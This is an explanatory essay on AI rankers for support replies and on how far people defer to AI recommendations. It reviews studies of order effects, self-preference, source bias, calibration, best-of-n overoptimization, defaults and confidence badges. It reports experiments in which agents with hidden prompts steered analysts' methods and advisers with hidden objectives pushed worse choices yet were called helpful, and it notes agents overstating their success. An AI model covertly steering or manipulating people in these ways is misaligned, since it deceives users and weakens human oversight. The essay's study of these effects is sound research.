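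*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

If they agree 77% of the time, *a* is about 87%. A model that was always right would then agree with the benchmark only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% agreement would mean it is right on about 64% of pairs.

The benchmark also leaves out the hardest comparisons. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Either each researcher was right on about 62% of pairs, by the same formula, or many pairs had no right answer. When a pair has no right answer, a recommendation label shows a preference that another expert might well disagree with.

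A commenter under the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The point about reasoning has some support, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But it was the only model that improved with effort both when it compared two proposals and when it scored them one at a time, so more effort doesn't reliably help every model.

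The average also hides a difference between two kinds of pairs. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its average of 60% over all 92 pairs implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Those 18 pairs are the most relevant to the shop because they resemble four drafts for one complaint.

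Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. On these pairs, the models' written justifications relied on this criterion anyway 42% of the time, and removing the question from the prompt raised their agreement by 17 percentage points. A shop could have the same problem if it tells a ranker to judge whether replies follow the refund policy, but the ranker favors the reply that addresses the customer most directly.

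### Order, authorship and source

*Order effects* are changes in a model's judgement caused only by the candidates' positions. Baig and colleagues isolated this effect by swapping the two proposals in a pair, and models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. In the shop, a shift of that size could lower the refund draft's stated chance of being the better one from 60% to 35%, which would move the "Recommended" label to the replacement. Kanke's models also favoured the experiment written first when they ranked other agents' proposals, but that result is harder to interpret because the first experiment was often the most obvious one.

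The usual way to remove the advantage of a favoured position is to show the model the candidates in every order and average the results. Averaging can't correct a model's poor judgement, though. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and the models whose results changed most with the order still tended to agree less with the researchers.

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own output beyond what the quality justifies. Detecting it requires an independent measure of quality, because a model that picks its own work may have done the better job. The harm depends on how good the alternative is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models tested on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On tasks like these, a ranker that favoured a model's work over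 an employee's would often pick the worse version.

In Kanke's tests, an agent's rankings agreed more with those of its own model and others from the same provider than with those of other companies' models. If one model drafts the replies and another from the same provider ranks them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the models, like two reviewers who read the same faulty order record, are not independent.

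Models also favour candidates from certain sources. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels or scholarly papers. The models searched the web and selected items from the results. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so every item appeared once in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others. For example, ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

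They then looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and counted how often a model that selected only one of the two chose the worse one.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Model selects the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

These are medians across models and types of request. Even when both sources were neutral, the models chose the worse item about one time in five, although it failed a requirement the user had stated. The 12 models did not include the strongest current ones, but there is little reason to assume that progress will remove the effect, since newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger source preferences than older ones.

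Hiding site names weakened the models' preference for certain sites, and putting a favoured site's name on an unchanged item made models select it more often. Song and colleagues suggest that models use the source to fill gaps in what they know about an item. This can be sensible, because a hotel may include breakfast even if its listing doesn't mention it. But a recommendation label can then reflect a website's reputation more than the offer. Supplying the missing information reduced the preference, as did a prompt warning against preconceptions about the source. A model can also learn to favour a source in training if that source happens to supply the better item more often in the examples.

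### Checking stated confidence

A ranker's mistakes would cause less trouble if it gave a low probability when it was likely to be wrong. To check whether it does, the shop can group past recommendations by the figure on the confidence badge and count how many in each group were right. In the invented numbers below, as before, 900 of 1,000 recommended replies are right.

| Badge | Replies | Right | Actual rate | Gap |
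|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points too low |
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 5 points too high |
| 99% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 3 points too high |

Averaging the gaps, weighted by group size, gives an *expected calibration error* of 4.5 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would hide most of these gaps, since the badges average 92.5% and the replies are right 90% of the time. The smallest gap is the most expensive here because, with the 60% reviewer's threshold of 97.7%, the shop would stop reviewing the "99%" group and lose about $1 on each of those 500 replies.

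The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong, so lower is better. A reply with a 90% badge has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The score depends on calibration and also on how well the forecaster tells good cases from bad ones. The badge in the table scores 0.0887, better than the 0.0900 for a badge that reads "90%" on every reply, because it separates the replies well enough to make up for its overconfidence. If each group's badge showed that group's actual share of right replies, the score would fall to 0.0862.

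Kanke's agents scored 0.192 (lower is better) when they estimated whether each experiment would pass its threshold, compared with 0.240 for a forecast that used the pass rate on the other papers. Fresh copies of the same models, given only the paper and a short description, forecast about as well as the agents that had worked on the proposals, often reading code and searching the literature. The average of six models' estimates scored slightly better than the agents, at 0.179.

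Kanke found that the two Claude models underestimated how often their experiments would pass, while the three GPT models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overestimated it. So a shop that replaces one model with another can't keep the old correction to its badges, even if the new model is better overall. The smallest GPT model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.251, about the same as answering "50%" every time.

Kanke cites *Agentic uncertainty reveals agentic overconfidence*, by Kaddour and colleagues (2026), and *Do large language models know what they are capable of?*, by Barkan, Black and Oliver Sourbut (2025), both of which found that agents overestimate their own success even on coding tasks where success is clearly defined. On such tasks, though, the developer can run the tests and ignore the stated confidence.

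### Picking the best of many

Writing more drafts raises the chance that at least one is excellent, but the benefit depends on whether the ranker can identify that draft. Kanke's agents gained little from choosing the best of five.

Even an objective test can mislead when it is used on many candidates. Suppose software tests pass every correct repair and 5% of wrong ones, and the assistant writes ten repairs and submits one that passes.

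| | Ordinary bug | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one repair is right | 20% | 2% |
| Chance that at least one of ten passes | 94% | 51% |
| Chance that a repair that passes is right | 83% | 29% |

Writing more repairs raises the middle row towards 100% but leaves the bottom row unchanged. On the hard bug, an assistant that makes enough attempts will almost always have a repair to submit, but about 70% of its submissions will be wrong. Better tests would help more than further attempts. If the tests passed only 0.5% of wrong repairs, about 80% of passing repairs for the hard bug would be right.

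When candidates are ranked by a graded score instead of simply passed or failed, adding more of them can make the winner worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller models to imitate its scores. They then had a small model pick the best of *n* answers and scored the winner with the large one. As *n* grew, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and could then fall. With enough answers to choose from, the small model increasingly picked ones that scored well because of its own errors. This goes further than the optimizer's curse, in which the top score is too high but the winner need not get worse.

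They fitted the large model's score with the formula

*d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *α* describes how fast quality improves at first and *β* how strongly the small model's mistakes reduce it, so quality peaks when *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*). The value of *d* grows slowly with the number of answers, from 0.80 for four to 1.90 for 100 and 2.43 for 1,000. A shop that ranks four drafts is therefore unlikely to be past the peak unless its ranker is very poor. If it moves to hundreds of drafts, a rising top score is no longer evidence that the replies are improving, so someone has to check a sample of the selected replies.

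## Experiments on how far people follow a recommendation

A poor ranking does less harm if the person who sees it notices the mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people do so in tasks with a known right answer, where they can count the wrong recommendations that people accept. They have also tested choices between two defensible options, where following the machine isn't a mistake but the results show how much of the decision was the person's own.

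### Two defensible options and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment causes. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether the cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

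The analysts had to make four choices about method before they could recommend anything. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent received a hidden prompt to argue for that option, but to stay honest and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

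The analysts' choices matched the coin flip 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the Chinese report *现实版“思想钢印”！* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the rate for each choice.

| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
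| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

The study's main measure was the difference between the two coin-flip groups in how often analysts chose a given option, which was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is equivalent to the 86% figure. Suppose 72% of choices follow the agent's recommendation and the other 28% would be the same either way. Because a coin flip sets the recommendation, it matches half of that 28% by chance, which gives 72% + 14% = 86%.

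In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent built the analysis, then argued against the plan on two points, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation".

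The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (*p* = 0.069), which can't be reliably distinguished from no effect in a trial of this size. The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (*p* = 0.110).

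By then the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each choice of method could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who checked only whether the recommendation fitted the estimate would have found nothing wrong with most of these reports.

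### Why following the agent was not an error

Overreliance usually means accepting a wrong recommendation, so measuring it requires a task with a right answer. Here, an analyst who followed the agent on all four choices would still have used a defensible method each time, saving effort without losing accuracy. The trial can therefore measure *deference*, but not how often analysts catch wrong recommendations.

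KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In those cases the agent's choice worked much like preselection, and the cooperative lost a second opinion. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The loss would be larger outside the experiment, where leans are not spread evenly by random assignment. An agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If twenty teams used that agent and reached the same conclusion, a reader could mistake one model's tendency for twenty independent judgements. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

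The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When asked afterwards why they had chosen one option over the other, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had always chosen the option the agent leaned toward were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 out of 100).

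These figures don't show that the analysts were deceiving themselves. When asked for reasons, they may not have thought to add where the reasons came from, and those who repeated a good argument may have been convinced by it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. In either case, a well-argued explanation gives a manager little evidence that an analyst thought independently.

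The trial has other limits. The agent was instructed to promote one side, which probably made it more persistent than an ordinary assistant. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analytics. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering earlier helps prevent researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results, which is a small concern for an effect of 72 points but a larger one for an effect with a *p*-value of 0.069.

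Another 11 analysts did the task without AI, which 凤凰网 reports was their choice. Their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used the agent. Six of the 11 made a serious error in method or code, compared with three of the 50. Chance alone would produce such a large gap in errors less than once in a thousand trials, but analysts who choose to work without AI may differ from the others in skill. The comparison still suggests that deference can have a benefit, since the agent that settled most of the judgement calls may also have prevented mistakes that would have made the results worthless.

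### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a marking task with a clear right answer. Each teacher saw one student's work, a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The work had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

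The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too low, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' region, subject and other characteristics, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. When the mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for low marks. However, an analysis of all the teachers together found that the direction of the error mattered.

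Megalokonomou explains the effect in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the source of the mark only after entering their own mark, so they may have used the rating to justify their decision. They also rated human markers as more able than the AI in both situations, although the gap was smaller for harsh marks.

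The AI label had a modest effect compared with how far all the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. When the suggested mark was too low, even teachers who had the answers checked for them and were told the suggestion came from a colleague gave marks that were off by almost half of the original error on average. Some of that gap may come from their ideas about marking, since several teachers commented that they take illness or family circumstances into account. No group marked the work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggestion caused.

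### Checking an AI's figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often people accepted wrong AI answers and how often they rejected right ones. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had written it themselves. Each worker checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong and three were right.

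Workers handled about two thirds of those seven correctly. Someone who rejected everything would have scored four out of seven, or 57%, so the workers' checking added only about ten percentage points. They corrected 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

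The researchers also varied the effort of disagreeing. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra step made workers accept more figures, both right and wrong, and accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra step and 66% without). In signal detection terms, it changed the workers' criterion but had little effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones. A shop that makes its support worker write a new reply whenever she rejects one should expect her to accept more replies, both good and bad.

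Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week before the task. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Whether sceptics make better reviewers depends on how often the machine is wrong, as the invented reviewers below show.

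| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Cases handled correctly if 3 of 7 suggestions are right | Cases handled correctly if 9 of 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 60% | 15% | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Sceptical | 75% | 30% | 72.9% | 70.5% |

More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave an advantage to people who rejected them freely. With a system that is right more often, the same scepticism could lower accuracy, though it could still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

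### Advice with a hidden purpose

Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested AI advisers that argued for a bad choice, whereas the wrong mark and the wrong emissions figures came without any argument. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment. The 233 participants rated four options, one designed to be the best, for an everyday decision such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. They then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and a third had the same objective and a set of persuasion techniques.

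The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that people preferred a worse option about five- to eightfold. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most people still called these advisers helpful. For financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% did so, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

User satisfaction is therefore a weak check on the quality of advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* provides further evidence. In that experiment, people who accepted more of a biased AI's advice made more errors and also found it more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). They had some awareness of their reliance, since those who accepted more advice also reported following it more (0.49). Asking people how much they relied on AI is therefore informative, but it gives a far from complete picture.

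A hiring experiment at the University of Washington shows a harm that nobody could find by checking one decision at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI models, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés. According to *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, people chose candidates from each group at equal rates without AI, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time with it. Most of the effects were smaller.

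As in the trial with the farming cooperative, each choice was defensible by itself because the candidates were similarly qualified. The discrimination appears only when somebody counts the choices across many shortlists. A reviewer who carefully examined each shortlist and found a qualified person at the top would approve every shortlist.

### Rejecting good advice and following it selectively

People also reject recommendations that are right. One suggestion in *Bias in the Loop* was a correct figure for BlackBerry's emissions, but recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted it. Lack of knowledge also led workers to accept most of the suggestions that broke the counting rules. The same person can therefore rely on recommendations too much in some cases and too little in others, depending on which cases she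 understands.

Beck and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showing that seeing a system fail can also cause algorithm aversion. They also cite Nourani and colleagues (2021), who found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues' own results don't fit this pattern. They made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had almost no effect on how workers treated the next seven. One possible reason is that some workers never noticed that the first three were wrong.

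*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it agrees with what one already believes, such as a stereotype about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested it in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other information that contradicted it. In their first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, and also found that participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

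The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, but they showed no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence depends partly on what people have recently learned to watch for. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the study had no group of civil servants from before the scandal to test it.

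These results seem to conflict with the one from the Greek teachers, who deferred more to an AI than to a person when the mark was harsh. Both experiments compare a machine's advice with the same advice from a person, so they measure how much more people defer to machines. Someone who shows no difference may still follow nearly all the advice from either source. The shop wants to know how many wrong refunds its worker stops, so the overall rate of following matters more to it than the difference between sources.

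### What expertise, workload and knowledge of AI change

Expertise could make people better at spotting a mistake or more willing to reject it. The emissions experiment suggests that specialist knowledge helps people spot mistakes, since ordinary workers failed mainly on figures that required it. The evidence that experts are more willing to reject advice is weaker.

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the 50 analysts in the farming trial, as the 凤凰网 report on false consensus also notes. With so few people, the trial could have detected only a large difference. But 90% of the analysts rated themselves proficient or expert, and they still followed the agent on most choices.

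Results were similar in the larger sample of teachers. Teachers' experience made no significant difference to the effect of the AI label. The effect was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap. Still, the results do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology will be the best at catching its errors.

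Experts can be influenced without admitting it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own professional judgement.

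The same article reports a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms, in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Perhaps on-screen prompts distract people who already look in the right places. But six readers is a very small sample, and if the researchers judged skill by scores without the computer, part of the decline could be regression to the mean, because the highest scores in any test usually include some luck.

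Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who found that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers set their own pace, and those who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Time spent is therefore an imperfect measure of careful review, since some workers may be slow because they are unsure.

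Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and identified professional expertise, AI literacy and the effort required for checking as interacting factors. This fits the mixed results. A general course on AI, for example, wouldn't have taught the emissions workers how to count purchased electricity. Knowing how AI systems fail should help most when the person also knows the subject and has time to check.

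### What a laboratory task leaves out

Randomised experiments can show that an AI label or an agent's lean changes what people do, because chance decides who sees which version. They are less useful for estimating how large the change would be at work, partly because wrong recommendations are much more common in the laboratory. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, as were four of the seven scored emissions figures. If a shop's recommended reply is right 99% of the time, a worker there may approve a hundred in a row before one needs to be stopped. A task with ten screens can't show how closely she will still be reading by then. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have been too short for fatigue effects to appear.

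Laboratory tasks also give people simpler evidence than they would face at work. The teachers had a checklist that made the fair mark easy to work out, and Goulas and colleagues expect that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely more on an AI or judge more independently. The participants also had little at stake, since completing the teachers' survey earned only a €0.50 donation to charity. A worker who can lose her job over a bad decision has a stronger reason to check the recommendation, but she may also have a stronger reason to agree with it, as the survey of Canadian judges and lawyers suggested.

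A high rate of accepting errors doesn't show that people would do better without the recommendation. Suppose a support worker chooses the right reply for 80% of complaints by herself, and the recommended reply is right for 90%. If she accepts every recommendation, she catches none of the errors, but she is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. Neither the teachers' experiment nor *Bias in the Loop* had a group that did the same task without suggestions, so neither can show whether the suggestions helped or harmed overall. To find out, the shop would have to have some workers answer complaints without seeing the label and compare their replies with the others'.

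## Experiments on order, confidence, reasons and preselected options

The experiments described so far mostly varied what the machine recommended or whom people thought the advice came from. A designer can also keep the same four drafts and ranking and change only the display, by reordering the drafts, selecting one in advance, or putting a percentage or a paragraph of reasons beside a draft. Any of these may help when the model is right and do harm when it is wrong, and average accuracy can hide both effects.

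### Moving the right answer up and down a list

Fingerprint examiners have long worked with ranked lists. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar prints, with the highest score first. An examiner then judges each candidate to be a match, a non-match or inconclusive.

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the ranking affects these decisions in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information* (2011). They published the main experiment in a journal with two colleagues in 2012. They inserted prepared lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who did not know about the study. Each of 160 crime-scene prints had five versions of its list. One version had no true match, and the others had it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions.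 Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and the examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

When the true match was on the list, examiners failed to identify it 27.4% of the time. Its position made little difference.

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.336). But examiners spent the most time on the candidate at the top of the list, and they missed more matches when they compared quickly. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a true match if it was below the top position, and this gap shrank as they took longer. The examiners chose how long to look, so the result doesn't prove that slowing them down would prevent misses.

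The examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly with the first or second candidate. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one match on the same list, which cannot be correct and may have been a mouse error. The other 12 still clustered near the top, possibly because the software had put the most similar wrong prints there. Examiners might have mistaken those prints for matches in any position. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false matches occurred on lists where the true match was further down, so a better candidate was available. Their point is fair but rests on very few errors.

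In two further experiments, they changed the displayed scores so that the candidates seemed further apart. This had no overall effect on misses. In one of these, they also varied the position of the true match, as before, and again found no overall effect of position on misses (*p* = 0.884).

Order has a clearer effect when people can stop looking. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google We Trust*, 2007) gave students Google's search results in the original order, with the top two swapped, or with the top ten reversed, and tracked their eye movements. The students preferred links near the top even when their summaries were less relevant. When the ranking was poor, the students examined the results more closely but still found the right answer much less often.

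The examiners had to judge every candidate, while the students could click the first link that looked good enough. A support worker who needs only one reply out of four is more like the students. If the shop wanted her to work like an examiner, it would have to ask her to judge each draft, and pay her for the extra time.

### An option that is already selected

Most evidence on preselection comes from research on *defaults*, the options that take effect if a person changes nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who end up with an option from 37% to 63%. The results varied widely, and in two studies making an option the default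 made people less likely to choose it.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the effect. Changing the selection takes effort, even if only a click. People may also read the default as advice, so the support worker might assume that the shop wants her to grant refunds. Finally, the default can become the starting point for comparison. With the refund selected, the worker may ask whether there is a reason to take it away from the customer, rather than which reply he is owed.

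The meta-analysis found larger effects in studies where the default seemed to work as an endorsement or as the status quo, but other differences between the studies could explain this. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues directly supports an effect of effort. People accepted more figures, both right and wrong, when rejecting one meant typing a replacement.

A default matters most when it differs from what people would otherwise choose. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 79% agreed when there was no default, 82% when donating was the default, and 42% when not donating was the default. Similarly, preselecting the right reply should change little for a worker who would have picked it anyway, but preselecting a wrong one could change a lot.

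None of these figures comes from people reviewing AI output, but they can be used to estimate the effect on the shop. Suppose preselection makes the worker 0.34 standard deviations less willing to reject any reply. That is half the pooled effect, because most default studies compare opposite defaults and the shop would be moving from no default to one. In a signal detection model where only her criterion changes, her catch rate for wrong replies falls from 60% to 47% and her false override rate from 2% to 0.8%. If the recommended reply is right 95% of the time, her review then saves $1.17 per complaint instead of $1.62. The real effect could be larger, because a worker has more reason to treat a ranker's choice as advice about the case than a donor has to treat a form's default as advice.

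### What a confidence badge can and cannot do

A confidence badge is meant to make people follow a model more when it is likely to be right and less when it is not. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model's predictions. Showing the model's confidence brought their trust closer to its actual reliability, but the decisions they made with the model were no more accurate.

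To see how both can be true, suppose the recommended reply has a 95% badge on half of the complaints and a 60% badge on the other half, and both badges are perfectly calibrated. A worker who always follows the recommendation is right 77.5% of the time. If she responds to the badges by following only the 95% replies and deciding the other half herself, her accuracy could rise or fall, depending on how good she is at that half.

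| Worker's own accuracy on the doubtful half | Accuracy over all complaints |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% |
| 60% | 77.5% |
| 75% | 85% |

Her reliance is more selective in every row, but the replies improve only if she has information the model lacks about the doubtful complaints. The complaints that are hard for the model are often hard for her too.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy could be gained by choosing between human and AI answers. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with online workers on questions about science, long texts, facts and deceptive AI behaviour. The model was right on 68.9% of questions, and the workers' majority answer on 49.9%. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about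 78%. A rule using both sides' calibrated confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over the model alone too small to distinguish from chance.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues measured this separation as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. On the questions about deceptive AI behaviour, it was about 50% for every method they tried, no better than guessing. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the numbers on the badges without adding information about which answers are more likely to be right.

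Poorly calibrated badges can do harm. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that when an AI's confidence figures were inaccurate, people had difficulty noticing, relied on the AI less appropriately and made worse decisions. In a second experiment, people who were told how well calibrated the AI was recognised the bad figures, but they trusted the AI so much less that they rejected too much good advice, and their decisions did not improve. A shop that finds its "99%" replies are right only 96% of the time would do better to correct the badge than to add a warning beside it.

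The wording of a badge also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. By contrast, the fingerprint examiners seemed to pay little attention to changes in the AFIS scores. Perhaps a similarity score, like the refund draft's 8.1 out of 10, is too hard to interpret as a chance of being right.

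### As many candidates as the doubt requires

The interface can show one draft when the model's confidence is high and several when it is low, instead of showing a confidence score for a single draft. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how many to show. The shop chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method builds sets that contain the right draft at least 90% of the time.

The shop first needs past complaints for which it knows the right draft. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right draft, so a high score means that the model did badly. For *n* past complaints and an error rate *α*, the shop sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

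*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 past complaints and a 10% error rate, *k* is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the interface shows every draft that the model gives a probability of at least 15% (1 − 0.85).

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D | Drafts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear complaint | 92% | 5% | 2% | 1% | A |
| Unclear complaint | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | A, B and C |

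The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets. If a new complaint is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest.

The 90% is an average, though, so the sets could contain the right draft for 99% of routine complaints and 81% of difficult ones. The guarantee can also fail if a new product brings in complaints unlike the old ones. Selecting from the four drafts can't help if none of them is right.

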